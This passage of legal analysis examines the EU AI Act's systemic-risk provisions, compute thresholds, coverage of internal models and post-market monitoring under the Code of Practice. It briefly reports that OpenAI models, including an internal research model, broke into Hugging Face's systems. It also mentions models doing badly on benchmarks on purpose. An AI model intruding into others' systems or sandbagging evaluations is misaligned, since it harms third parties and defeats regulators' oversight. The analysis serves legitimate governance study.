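| Third draft, March 2025 | Cyber offence; CBRN; loss of control; harmful manipulation | Separate list, with discrimination now on it |
| Final text, July 2025 | CBRN; loss of control; cyber offence; harmful manipulation | Required search across five types |

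The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) no longer lists automated AI research, meaning the use of models to speed up the development of other models, as a separate item, but includes it under loss of human oversight. The final text still mentions models that autonomously create or improve other models. Hugging Face had complained that automated research is "not in itself a risk", only something that could contribute to one, and the drafters seem to have agreed.

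Discrimination's place on the list was insecure even before the drafters removed it. The second draft described it as a risk from "model propensities", whereas Article 3(65) refers to capabilities. That description makes sense in everyday terms, since bias is a tendency. But advocates of a strict reading of the Act could point out that the drafters themselves had not traced this risk to a capability.

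The second draft also set out the considerations the drafters had used to choose the risks. Some came from Article 3(65). The drafters also asked whether major international reports recognised the risk, whether a model provider could meaningfully assess it, and whether someone had already shown how to do so. These practical questions are reasonable when writing a workable code, but none of them is part of the Act's definition, and they favour the dangers that AI companies were already testing for. The final appendix no longer lists them among the characteristics of a systemic risk, although it still refers to international approaches, as Article 56(1) requires.

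In a box in the same draft, the AI Office observed that the notion of systemic risk must mean the same for every provider, including those that never sign the Code, and that the list might therefore be "better placed" in official guidelines. This was a fair point, and it partly supports the industry's case, because a list in a voluntary code is harmless to providers that don't sign only if the Commission doesn't treat it as the meaning of Article 3(65). The list stayed in the Code, and recital (i) requires signatories to read the chapter in accordance with any guidance from the AI Office.

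### Harmful manipulation

Of the four specified risks, harmful manipulation has drawn the most precise legal objection. The unsigned paper *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* asked the drafters to remove it from the compulsory list and instead encourage companies to consider it. An entry in the German parliament's lobby register (Lobbyregister), *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (2026), shows that Microsoft Deutschland GmbH filed the paper, which it sent to the German economy ministry on 8 April 2025.

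Microsoft's paper gives three reasons. Manipulation, broadly understood, is not specific to a model's high-impact capabilities. It depends on context and on how companies build their products, so it is especially hard to measure in the model alone. And Article 5 of the Act already prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques.

The argument from Article 5 is the weakest. That article bans AI systems that distort people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision, where this causes or is likely to cause significant harm. The ban is hard to apply to someone who asks an ordinary chatbot for ten thousand political messages, each tailored to a different voter, and then posts them by hand. The chatbot hasn't manipulated its user, and the voters never interact with it. The Code covers this case because it refers to enabling manipulation. Article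 5 also doesn't require a model provider to test anything before release.

An existing ban is no reason to skip an assessment. Biological attacks and computer intrusion are crimes in every EU country, but model providers still cannot ignore those risks.

The argument about products and models is stronger, but excluding every risk that depends on the product would leave the list nearly empty. A model's persuasiveness does depend on its instructions, the information it has about the person and the length of the conversation, and the company that builds the product controls much of that. But cyber offence also depends on the product. A model that can run programs and search the internet is far better at hacking than the same model in a plain chat window. Under recital (b) of the Code, a provider should take account of the systems into which others may foreseeably integrate the model. Recital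 110 of the Act includes access to tools and release strategies among the factors that influence systemic risk.

That leaves specificity, where Microsoft has its best point. States ran effective propaganda campaigns long before frontier models existed. Hugging Face made a similar objection to the third draft, saying it saw no convincing evidence that state-of-the-art performance played a major role in problems such as misinformation on platforms. It added that the draft left developers to define "harmful" and "manipulation" themselves, and that their commercial interests may conflict with public health. MediaLaws' *AI Code of Practice 2nd draft analysis* had already criticized the second draft for leaving providers a significant margin to decide when something amounts to election manipulation.

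The drafters dealt with some of this in the final wording. The first draft had included "loss of trust in the media" and the "oversimplification of knowledge". These are real concerns, but they could hardly be specific to any one model. Appendix 1.4 instead refers to significantly enhanced capabilities for persuasion, deception and personalised targeting, above all in long conversations and where people can't reasonably detect the influence. An older model that can write only a generic leaflet falls outside that description. The new wording comes close to the link between the risk and the model's high-impact capabilities that the Disruptive Competition Project had asked for.

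The case for keeping manipulation on the list is reasonable, though weaker than the case for cyber offence. Recital 110 also supports keeping it, since it mentions disinformation and negative effects on democratic processes. Microsoft's remaining objection is that manipulation is hard to measure. That affects how much testing the Commission can fairly demand, but not whether the risk is systemic, because Article 3(65) doesn't require a risk to be easy to measure. Microsoft signed the Code with manipulation still on the list.

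### The fundamental-rights complaint

The negotiators who wrote to Henna Virkkunen in March 2025 thought the Code covered too little. They included Brando Benifei, who steered the Act through the European Parliament, and Carme Artigas, who represented the governments during the Spanish presidency. The negotiators pointed to the words "fundamental rights" in Article 3(65) and to the list in Recital 110.

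The European Commission's *Recital 110* page lists risks to which international approaches have drawn attention, including problems of control, chemical and biological weapons, offensive cyber capabilities, self-replicating models, "harmful bias and discrimination", and disinformation or harm to privacy. Appendix 1.4 cites this recital as one of its sources. Its drafters kept weapons, hacking and control, and recast disinformation as manipulation, but they left out bias and privacy. The recital does not explain why some of its items should be compulsory and others not.

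The negotiators also accused the drafters of confusing which models fall under the stricter rules with which risks the providers of those models must assess. A model's capabilities help decide whether it falls under those rules. In the negotiators' view, capabilities play no part in deciding which risks to assess after that, and the provider must assess every large-scale risk that its model may pose.

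This reading doesn't match the text, though it is an attractive way to organise the law. The words "specific to the high-impact capabilities" are in the definition of systemic *risk*, not only in the rules for classifying models. The negotiators left those words out when they quoted the definition. A court would hesitate to adopt a reading that gives half a sentence of the Act no effect, even if people who negotiated it say they meant something else.

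However, the same sentence offers some support for a broader reading, because a risk's significant impact can come from the models' "reach". The number of people who use a model has little to do with whether its abilities are at the frontier. If "specific" limited the definition to dangers that only the most advanced models can create, reach would matter in very few cases, such as a new ability that does damage only when hundreds of millions of people use it. Legislators mentioned reach on equal terms with direct harm, so they probably meant it to matter in more cases than that.

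CDT also draws arguments from other parts of the Act, including its definition of serious incidents. Under Article 3(49), these include breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. On the strict reading, a provider would have to report such a breach even though it never had to look for the danger beforehand. This is odd but not contradictory, because a provider's duty to report harms can cover more than its duty to predict them.

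As CDT quotes it, the third draft justified the change by treating these risks as "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws", such as the EU's data-protection and platform laws. CDT examined each of these laws. A product built on a powerful model may not count as high-risk, in which case the Act's rights protections for high-risk systems don't apply to it. Where they do apply, the firm has to address only risks that it can reasonably reduce through the design of its own product or by giving users information. A recruitment company, for example, cannot retrain the model it rents. Data-protection law covers personal data, but authorities judge its application to AI models case by case. The platform law applies only to very large services, and the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for dominant platforms, contains no rights assessment.

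CDT overstates one part of this, because a recruitment company can make design choices such as testing its product for bias, filtering the results or switching to another model. But the drafters' reasoning has become weaker since CDT wrote. The Digital Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk systems, so the main rights protections the drafters deferred to don't apply yet.

The drafters' second explanation was that risks to rights arise more clearly in finished products than in models. Civil society groups argued in a joint letter published by CDT (2025) that such risks arise at both levels. They also rejected the drafters' appeal to the safety frameworks that many companies already use. Only one of the industry frameworks the drafters mentioned, they said, set out to address human rights and child sexual abuse material in a meaningful way. If that is right, the drafters were partly asking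 companies to continue what they had already chosen to do.

The final text drops the separate list of less important risks. Signatories must look for risks of all five types, including rights and non-discrimination, and the list of risk sources now includes "capabilities that could cause the persistent and serious infringement of fundamental rights". This is a smaller improvement on the third draft than it seems. According to CDT, the third draft already told providers to consider these risks where they were reasonably foreseeable, and to select them only if they were specific to high-impact capabilities. The risks are no longer labelled optional, but the final text keeps that second condition, which would exclude most of the risks the critics care about.

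Systemic risks may also differ in whether companies must define "risk tiers" for them. These are levels of danger that a company sets in advance, and it must say what safeguards it would need at each. Tech Policy Press' *Human Rights Are Universal, Not Optional* quotes the drafters' note on the third draft, which made tiers compulsory only for the selected risks. The final Measure 1.1 still refers to the systemic risks for which signatories have "defined" tiers, which implies that some risks on the list may have none.

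### Remote dangers and everyday ones

Hugging Face also thought the list was too narrow, but it wanted some risks removed as well. In December 2024 it argued that the first draft favoured "remote and unlikely hazards" and nearly missed the main way in which these models would cause large-scale harm, namely careless commercial use on an enormous scale. Its examples included errors in AI-written code causing a worldwide outage like the one caused by a faulty CrowdStrike update in July 2024, and biases that add up when the same person encounters the same model in several institutions.

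After the third draft came out, Hugging Face described loss of control as closer to science fiction than to a plausible hazard, and cited a study concluding that language models posed no immediate biological risk. It recommended moving at least these two risks and manipulation to the optional list until the next review.

Part of Hugging Face's concern was practical. Large companies could produce some test results on loss of control, whatever their value, while small open-source developers relied on shared scientific methods that did not yet exist. The drafters expected the rules to cover only five to fifteen companies, but Hugging Face doubted this because small teams were increasingly building models near the state of the art.

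This fails as a legal argument against the list. The Act's definition of risk can cover an unlikely catastrophe, so a provider can't ignore one just because it seems remote. Hugging Face was also judging the models of early 2025, which are far weaker than current ones, while the Act's definition of systemic risk tracks the most advanced models. A risk that was remote when the Code was drafted can become concrete while the Code is still in force.

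The complaint about missing risks is stronger. Widespread dependence on a few models, and the shared failures that result, fit the words "propagated at scale across the value chain" better than any of the four specified risks. The second draft included "single points of failures" among the things signatories would consider. Under the final text, companies have to infer this risk from the general examples about critical sectors and major accidents.

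### A law that lists its risks

The EU had dealt with systemic risk on the internet two years before the AI Act, and it did so the other way round. The Digital Services Act of 2022 requires very large online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, to assess and reduce systemic risks. As Carey points out, that law never defines the term. Instead, its Article 34 lists four categories that every such platform must assess:

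- the spread of illegal content;
- negative effects on fundamental rights;
- negative effects on civic discourse, elections and public security;
- negative effects concerning gender-based violence, public health, minors, and people's physical and mental well-being.

The Digital Services Act lists the systemic risks that platforms must assess, including risks to fundamental rights, but doesn't define the term. The AI Act defines it but has no such list. A platform therefore cannot leave fundamental rights out of its assessment on the ground that smaller platforms also discriminate, whereas a model provider can make roughly that argument about bias under Article 3(65). The negotiators who wrote to Virkkunen cited the Digital Services Act as a model for reading the AI Act, but the comparison works against them, because the same institutions had explicitly made rights compulsory in the earlier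 law and chose different wording for the AI Act.

The platform law also suggests that a list and a flexible rule are less opposed than both sides assume. Its categories are broad enough that most new dangers fit one of them without an amendment. They resemble the five types of risk in the Code's Appendix 1.1 far more than the four specific dangers in Appendix 1.4. Legislators could have put the five types into the AI Act as compulsory headings and left the particular dangers to a code.

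A list in the law would not have guaranteed serious assessments, however, because companies that must assess a category can still choose the least uncomfortable part of it. CDT cites an early analysis that found the platforms' first risk reports concentrated on what users do and neglected risks from the design of the services, including their algorithms.

### Wider, narrower or the same

On the open route, the Code applies the Act's definition almost word for word. A company following it would probably not identify a risk outside Article 3(65) unless it misapplied the three characteristics. The long list of examples, which refers to non-human welfare and concentration of power, only suggests where to look. Each candidate still has to meet the definition, so the list does not expand it.

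The objection that the Code widens the Act's definition is stronger for the closed route, where a signatory must include the four risks without asking whether they meet the definition for its own model. A provider whose model is poor at chemistry still has to deal with chemical weapons. But Article 55(1)(b) requires providers to assess "possible" systemic risks, and a provider can hardly know that its model doesn't add to a danger without checking. The Code also allows the depth of scrutiny to vary with the risk. For cyber offence, weapons and loss of control, the compulsory list prevents an argument that the company would almost certainly lose. Reasonable lawyers could disagree about whether manipulation meets the definition. The list settles that question for signatories, but a company outside the Code could still contest the answer.

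The Code may well narrow the definition in practice, although the search it sets out covers every type of harm in Article 3(65). Companies have limited staff for this work and will spend their time first on the risks they can't avoid assessing. For other risks, the company itself decides whether a risk is "specific" to high-impact capabilities, and it would have to pay for the assessment if it said yes. The Act permits a strict reading of "specific", but its references to reach and to fundamental rights make a moderate reading more convincing. It is not yet known how the Commission reads the word, since by late November 2026 it had only sent questions to providers.

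## Which models the duties cover

The duties in Article 55 apply only to models that the Act classifies as having systemic risk. Under Article 51, that classification depends in practice mostly on how much computation went into training the model. The threshold has stayed the same since legislators agreed on it in 2023. Companies have trained increasingly large models since then, so the duties now cover more of them. The Code's drafters and industry both think the rules could end up covering too many models.

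### The 10^25 threshold

The European Commission's official online copy of *Article 51* lists two ways a general-purpose model can be classified as having systemic risk. A model qualifies automatically if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. It also qualifies if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent, either on the Commission's own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts that advises the AI Office.

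Because capabilities are hard to compare, Article 51(2) presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one piece of arithmetic on numbers with a decimal point, such as an addition or a multiplication. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, would reach the threshold in less than twelve days.

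The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*, published on 18 July 2025, explain which computation to count. That version still seems to be current. The guidelines don't bind providers, because only the EU Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. A provider must count all computation that contributed to the model's abilities, including any used to generate private training data with another model. If it generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten, it must count the computation for all 100. It can leave out safety testing and failed experiments, and its estimate may be off by up to 30%.

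A provider can also leave out of its total the computation used to train a "parent" model for distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one. A company could therefore use far more than 10^25 FLOP on a parent it never sells and stay below the threshold with a smaller model that has many of the same abilities. *AI Act and Tech Neutrality* (2025), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, lists distillation, fine-tuning and specialised smaller models as reasons why the threshold "may quickly become a poor proxy for risk". Computation is still a convenient measure because a company can estimate it before the model exists, when it can only forecast test scores.

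Article 52 requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. Companies reserve their chips well in advance, so under the guidelines, they should estimate a model's training compute before the main training run starts. A provider whose estimate is below 10^25 floating-point operations has to keep counting, because the guidelines treat everything it later does to the model as part of the same model's life. Months of extra training after release can therefore push the model over the threshold. A provider that fails to notify risks a fine, and the Commission can classify the model anyway.

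### Designation below the threshold

The Commission can also designate a model that used less than 10^25 FLOP. In doing so it must consider the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, which the law firm WilmerHale's *Navigating Generative AI Under the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) sets out:

- the number of parameters, the values a model learns in training;
- the quality or size of the data set;
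- the amount of computation used in training;
- the kinds of input and output the model handles;
- benchmarks and evaluations of its capabilities;
- its impact on the EU market due to its reach;
- the number of users.

A European Commission FAQ adds that a model's autonomy and tool use can be decisive under the capabilities criterion. This matters for AI agents, which can do a great deal with a modest model if they can use the right software.

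The criteria give the Commission wide discretion because the Act assigns them no weights. However, the Commission can designate only general-purpose models whose capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. A designated provider can ask the Commission to reconsider after six months, but it must give new reasons.

### Five to fifteen providers, or hundreds of models

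The chairs and vice-chairs who led drafting of the Safety and Security chapter published a statement with the final Code, and the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page reproduces that statement. They wrote that they had assumed "only about 5-15 providers" would be subject to the systemic-risk duties, and had repeatedly told the AI Office so. Their examples of covered models were OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were near the frontier in July 2025. They argued that the threshold may have been right when it covered a handful of models, but that estimates suggested hundreds would exceed it within a few years.

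The chairs argue, as industry does, that systemic risk is specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so a threshold that catches models well behind the frontier no longer fits the definition. Their practical reason was that the Code requires a full risk assessment before release, continuing evaluation and regular reports, and its drafters had weighed those burdens for a few of the richest companies in the industry. A firm that trains a mediocre model in 2027 with slightly more than 10^25 FLOP would face the same commitments if it signed. The chairs probably also had the regulator's capacity in mind, since the same statement urged the Commission to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people, more than twice the number who worked on AI safety there in 2026.

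There is no good public count of models above the threshold. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models were likely to pass it in the coming months, and the chairs' figure of "hundreds" is also still a forecast. Tech Jack Solutions' *Epoch AI May 7 Data* (2026), a vendor's blog post, relays a count of more than 30 by the research group Epoch AI. That count dates from May 2026, and many developers don't disclose how much computation they use, so it is best treated as a minimum.

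The forecast also compares a number of providers with a number of models. The chairs drafted for 5 to 15 providers and warned about hundreds of models, but one company can easily have ten models above the threshold. The legal count is also lower because the guidelines define a model broadly, so a provider's later versions count as one model if they come from the same main training run.

The Commission's first requests for information are better evidence of how many companies the duties cover. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that the Commission is reviewing safety answers from more than 30 companies, which would be at least twice the chairs' upper figure. But the article seems to have combined the safety and copyright questions, since Henna Virkkunen says only about ten companies received safety questions. That number fits the chairs' assumption,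 although the AI Office may have started with the leading companies and left others above the threshold for later.

The duties can also extend to companies that modify someone else's model. Under the guidelines, such a company becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original. If the original had systemic risk, the modified model has it too, and the modifier owes the Article 55 duties. Few companies currently use that much computation on a modification, and the Commission calls the criterion "primarily forward-looking". As modifications use more computation, more companies will meet the criterion, especially those that build on powerful models whose weights anyone can download.

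### How the Commission could narrow the category

The chairs listed several tools, and the Commission already has all of them.

The most direct option is to raise the threshold. Under Article 51(3), the Commission "shall adopt" delegated acts to do this when necessary. A delegated act changes details of a law, and the European Parliament and the national governments can veto it. Recital 111, as Mishcon de Reya reproduces it, calls 10^25 an "initial threshold" that the Commission should adjust over time. According to Bertuzzi, experts and EU governments had urged an update, but by April 2026 the Commission had not committed to one. Legislators did not change Article 51 when they amended the Act in July 2026.

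Raising the threshold would fit the Act's definition, which compares models only with each other. But a model that could help someone plan a cyberattack in 2025 is just as helpful to that person now that better models exist. If the threshold followed the frontier, the rules would no longer cover that model's provider, or any company that later trains a model of the same ability, even though the danger would be unchanged. Recital 111 is unclear on whether to raise the threshold. It mentions "algorithmic improvements" as a reason to adjust it, but better algorithms let a company reach a given ability with less computation, which is an argument for lowering it. The choice depends on whether the Act is meant to cover the most advanced models or all models above some level of danger. The wording of Article 3(64) supports the first reading, and the guidelines confirm that high-impact capabilities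 do not refer to a fixed level.

The Commission could also make it easier to rebut the presumption. Suppose a start-up plans a training run of 1.3×10^25 FLOP while the leading companies use many times as much. It must notify the Commission, but it can argue at once that its model will not be among the most advanced, and support this with forecast test scores, the model's size and the data it will use. The start-up bears the burden of proof, and its arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. It must fulfil all the duties while the Commission decides. If the Commission agrees, the duties end on the day it informs the start-up, which must notify again if the facts change substantially. The start-up cannot argue that its safeguards make the model harmless, because the guidelines treat safeguards as a way of carrying out the duties, not as grounds for exemption.

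The chairs wanted the rebuttal mechanism to be "rapid and reliable". The guidelines give companies a right to be heard and a reasoned decision, but set no deadline for that decision. Article 52(2) allows a rebuttal only "exceptionally". That restriction works if nearly every model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is at the frontier. If most are not, the Commission will have to grant exceptions routinely or apply the duties to models that don't match the definition.

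Third, the Commission could announce enforcement priorities. The chairs asked it to state that the duties apply only to risks specific to the frontier of capabilities. The duties would then cover fewer risks and fewer companies, and the statement would favour the strict reading of "specific", under which most forms of bias fall outside the Act. Priorities are quick to adopt, but they don't change the law. A company that relied on them would still owe the duties, the Commission could change its priorities, and any firm that builds products on the model could still file a complaint with the AI Office.

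Finally, the chairs suggested exploring thresholds based on capabilities. These would address both of the computation threshold's errors, since a test of ability can exclude a large but weak model and include a small but strong one. However, it would be difficult to agree on the test. Companies could train their models to do well on a published benchmark, or have them do badly on purpose, and the benchmark would need frequent revision. The guidelines describe training computation as "an imperfect proxy" but consider it the most suitable approach at present.

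### A biology model that may be too specialised

ESM3, a family of models from the company EvolutionaryScale, predicts and designs proteins. A user supplies part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and the model fills in the rest. Such tools help develop vaccines, but they might also help someone design a more dangerous pathogen. In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) argue that the Act should cover ESM3 but probably doesn't.

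Qureshi and colleagues divide a biological attack into seven steps, from the intention to cause harm to the release of the agent, and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier: designing the agent, building it, learning from tests and turning it into a weapon. They cite Recital 110 of the Act, which mentions lower barriers to weapons development as a systemic risk, and Annex XIII, which mentions biological sequences among the kinds of input and output to consider. They conclude that ESM3 meets many of the criteria that the Act associates with systemic risk, and that the Commission could designate it although its training used less than 10^25 FLOP.

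But Article 51 covers only *general-purpose* models. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP, a hundredth of the systemic-risk threshold, and it can generate language, or images or video from text. ESM3 works with proteins and isn't conversational. The guidelines' examples of models that are too narrow include one that only transcribes speech and one that only models weather or physical systems.

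The guidelines are less of a barrier than the paper suggests. They allow for a model that fails the usual test but "exceptionally" displays significant generality, so the Commission could include a protein model without rewriting them. The Act itself is a bigger obstacle because it requires a model to perform "a wide range of distinct tasks". Predicting a protein's structure and designing a new protein are distinct tasks, but both belong to one area of biology. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) summarises a framework by Burden and colleagues that judges generality by four broad abilities, including comprehension and logical reasoning. ESM3 would probably do badly on it. Annex XIII mentions biological sequences, but this doesn't settle whether protein models are covered, because the annex applies to models that are already general-purpose, and some of those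 handle biological data alongside text.

One of the paper's figures also looks wrong. It gives 1.07×10^24 FLOP as the training computation of the smallest ESM3 model, which has 1.4 billion parameters and is the version anyone can download. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter for each token, or unit of training data. With the paper's figure of 771 billion tokens, that gives about 6.5×10^21 FLOP for the smallest model and about 4.5×10^23 for the largest, which has 98 billion parameters. The estimate for the largest model is much closer to the paper's figure. The downloadable model, which is the paper's main concern, therefore probably falls below 10^23 as well.

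The evidence of danger is also thin. Qureshi and colleagues acknowledge that their ratings of the seven steps are subjective and not backed by experiments, and they cite other researchers who think biological tools are unlikely to add much to real-world risk. Even so, the paper identifies a gap. If a specialised model turned out to make weapons much easier to build, its provider might have no Article 55 duties, while the provider of a chatbot that knows less biology would have to assess biological risk.

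Amending the Act would be the most secure of the paper's remedies, but also the slowest. The quickest is for the Commission to designate ESM3 under a broader reading of "generality", ideally with revised guidelines. Because legislators would have no part in either step, industry groups could object that the Commission was extending the law by interpretation. They would have a better case here than they have against most of the Code, because this chapter of the Act applies only to models that count as "general-purpose".

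### Models that never leave the company

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to OpenAI's technical report, quoted by Andrš (2026) in the Lawfare article *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role. Andrš argues that companies cannot assume the Act does not apply to such models. Whether the Act covers unreleased models will matter more as AI companies use them to develop new ones.

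At first sight, the Act's wording favours the companies. A company becomes a model's provider by placing it on the EU market, which means supplying it there for the first time in the course of a commercial activity, and a company that keeps a model to itself does not supply it. By contrast, the Act also covers AI *systems* that a company puts into service for its own use. The definition of a general-purpose model also excludes research models and prototypes before release. Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers*, a page by an AI safety organisation, concedes that internal models are "not obviously" within the Act's scope, whereas California's law on frontier AI expressly mentions internal deployment.

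Nine months before the Lawfare article, Pistillo (2025) examined four readings of the Act that could bring these models under its duties, along with the objections, in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, a memorandum for Apollo Research. The most important reading relies on Recital 97, under which a model counts as placed on the market if its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. Staff at leading AI companies usually use a model through tools, with permissions to run code and read files, and Apollo Research argues that this makes the model part of a system.

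The argument relies heavily on Recital 97, but the Commission has adopted part of it. Its guidelines treat a model as placed on the market if, for example, a company could not serve its customers without using the model internally, or if that use affects people's rights in the EU. The recital goes further by stating that the most capable models should always be subject to the relevant obligations.

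An unreleased model that writes much of the code for a company's commercial chatbot could fit the Commission's example. The model in the Hugging Face incident is a harder case. The Act does not apply to models that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research, and a model labelled "research" is the obvious candidate for that exception. Whether the exception applies would depend on what else OpenAI used the model for. It is also difficult to describe a model that only engineers in California use as being on the EU market, even if it damages a company with users in Europe.

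The guidelines treat a model's development and later release as parts of one lifecycle, which narrows the gap in coverage of internal models. If a company releases any version from a main training run, the earlier internal versions from that run count as the same model, and the duty to assess risks covers its development. The duties may not cover a model that a company never releases in any form, or one that it uses only to train other models.

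The Code's text covers more models than a cautious reading of the Act does. Under Measure 1.1, a signatory must take into account the models it is "developing, making available on the market, and/or using" when it writes its safety framework, the document that sets out how it manages systemic risk. A signatory that left its most capable in-house model out of the framework would have trouble reconciling that with its commitment, while a company that never signed could still argue that the Act doesn't cover the model.

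## Monitoring a model after release

Once a company releases a model, people use it in ways its testers never tried. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to do post-market monitoring, but Article 55 does not list that duty for model providers. The Code includes it as Measure 3.5, and industry papers have objected to the requirement since the second draft.

### A duty written for products

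Article 72 applies only to high-risk systems, and the July 2026 amendments did not change that, as the heading on the European Commission's *Article 72* page shows. A provider's monitoring system must "actively and systematically collect, document and analyse" data on the product's performance throughout its lifetime, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 72* page. The provider uses this data, some of which comes from organisations that use the product, to check that the product still complies with the Act. The product's technical documentation must include a written monitoring plan, according to *Chapter IX*, an online copy of this part of the Act.

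According to the European Commission's *Recital 155* page, monitoring should let providers learn from how people use their systems, improve the design and correct faults in time. It also helps with systems that continue to "learn" after release. The same reasons apply to a model that thousands of products share, but the legislators imposed the duty only on providers of high-risk systems.

The Act's drafters could not have just copied Article 72 into the chapter on models, because a company that monitors a CV filter checks it against a fixed set of requirements for high-risk systems, and general-purpose models have no such set. Article 55(1)(b) requires the provider to assess and mitigate systemic risks, including those that stem from the model's use. The provider therefore needs to know how the model is being used to tell whether it is still as safe as the provider estimated.

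An industry lawyer could reply that Article 55(1)(b) concerns "possible" risks, which a company can assess by predicting before release how people will use the model. The wording allows this reading, but Recital 114 supports a duty that continues after release. Even so, Article 55 does not require the documented, systematic data collection that Article 72 does.

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, drafted by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, cites the same provisions, Article 55(1) and Recital 114, as the legal basis for Commitment 3, which contains the monitoring measure. It does not cite Article 72. It treats monitoring as one step in analysing a risk, alongside testing the model and estimating how likely and severe the harm would be.

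### What Measure 3.5 requires

Signatories must carry out "appropriate" monitoring to learn whether a systemic risk may have become unacceptable and whether they have to update their Model Report, the document that explains to the AI Office why they consider the model's risks acceptable. They must also use "best efforts", a weaker commitment, to gather information for their forecasts of when they will have a model more dangerous than any they have now.

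The Code's glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk. A company can therefore leave out monitoring that would reveal nothing about such a risk, such as tracking how often a chatbot gets restaurant opening hours wrong. Monitoring also has to fit each risk the company has identified. For cyber offence, a company might search newly discovered malware for signs that its model wrote the code. That search would be useless for harmful manipulation, and the company would probably learn more about that risk by talking to election researchers.

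The information can concern the model's capabilities, its propensities, its "affordances" (what it has access to, such as tools) or its effects. The drafters joined these with "and/or", which leaves companies some choice. They then listed eleven example methods, which fall into roughly four groups:

- Hearing from other people: user feedback, reporting channels that may be anonymous, incident forms, rewards for finding faults, and regular talks with those affected.
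- Watching public sources, such as software repositories, known malware, forums and social media, for patterns of use.
- Research by others: public leaderboards, tests run by a community of users, and scientific studies that the company supports.
- Examining the company's own data: privacy-preserving analysis of what goes into and comes out of the model, information on breaches of its terms of use, and hidden "chains of thought", the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers.

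Only the last group is likely to involve what customers type. Signatories must "take into account" the list but don't have to use any particular method on it. Under Measure 10.1, a signatory keeps track of the key decisions in its risk assessment so that it can show them to the AI Office on request, and a decision to do without usage data would probably count as one.

The one firm requirement in Measure 3.5 about where to monitor is that a signatory that provides or deploys AI systems built on its own model must monitor the model as part of those systems. OpenAI therefore has to monitor its GPT models inside ChatGPT, but it does not have to monitor them inside a hospital's letter-writing software built by another company. The measure doesn't specify how closely the signatory must monitor, or whether it must store conversations. Because the requirement covers deploying as well as providing,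 it seems to include tools that a signatory builds on its released model for its own staff. It does not cover a model that never leaves the company, because monitoring under the Code begins when the signatory places the model on the market.

The flexible list is especially useful to companies that let anyone download their models, since they cannot see what happens on other people's computers. These companies can still search public sources, support research and monitor their own chatbots if they have them. The drafters allowed for this difference in the method on hidden chains of thought, where their example was models that the public can't download.

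Under Measure 1.2, a signatory that finds something worrying must widen or deepen its risk assessment, or repeat the whole process if the findings call for it. It must also consider the findings when it decides which risks to list as systemic, so it can add a risk that nobody expected at release. If it concludes that a risk is no longer acceptable, Measure 4.2 requires it to take appropriate measures, which may mean restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model.

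### When a company must update its report

The Model Report is where the AI Office sees the results. A company writes the first version before release. Besides justifying the decision to go ahead, it must describe the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. Measure 7.6 then requires an update whenever the company has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" the justification. The examples are:

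- One of the conditions that the company itself described has come about.
- The model's capabilities, propensities or affordances have changed materially or will do so, for instance through further training, new tools or more computing power at run time.
- The model's use, or the way companies build it into products, has changed materially or will do so.
- A serious incident or a near miss has occurred with this model or a similar one.
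- New developments suggest that the original assessment was materially wrong, for instance because testers have found better methods.

The deadline depends on who caused the change. Suppose a company justified its release partly by saying that the model could not run programs, and four months later wants to add a tool that lets it do so. The company must complete a full new assessment and update the report before customers get the tool. If users find a way to defeat the model's safeguards, the company has a "reasonable amount of time" after learning of it. In both cases, the company gives the AI Office access to the new version within five business days of confirming the update. A company acting in good faith can take up to 15 business days if it sends an interim report without delay.

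Even when nothing has gone wrong, a signatory must give the AI Office an updated report at least every six months for models that are among its most capable on the market. It is exempt if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed since the last report, if it will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model for every risk on the list. A company that keeps the same model on sale for a year and keeps improving it will therefore owe these reports, but one that replaces its best model every few months may seldom owe any.

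The six-month rule goes further than anything in Article 55, which requires providers to report serious incidents but not to send regular reports on their models. The drafters also cited Article 56(5), under which participants in a code report regularly to the AI Office. That is a sound basis for applying the rule to signatories, but the Commission cannot use it to demand six-monthly reports from Meta, which has not signed. Meta would only have to show, when asked, that its assessment was up to date.

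### The industry's objections

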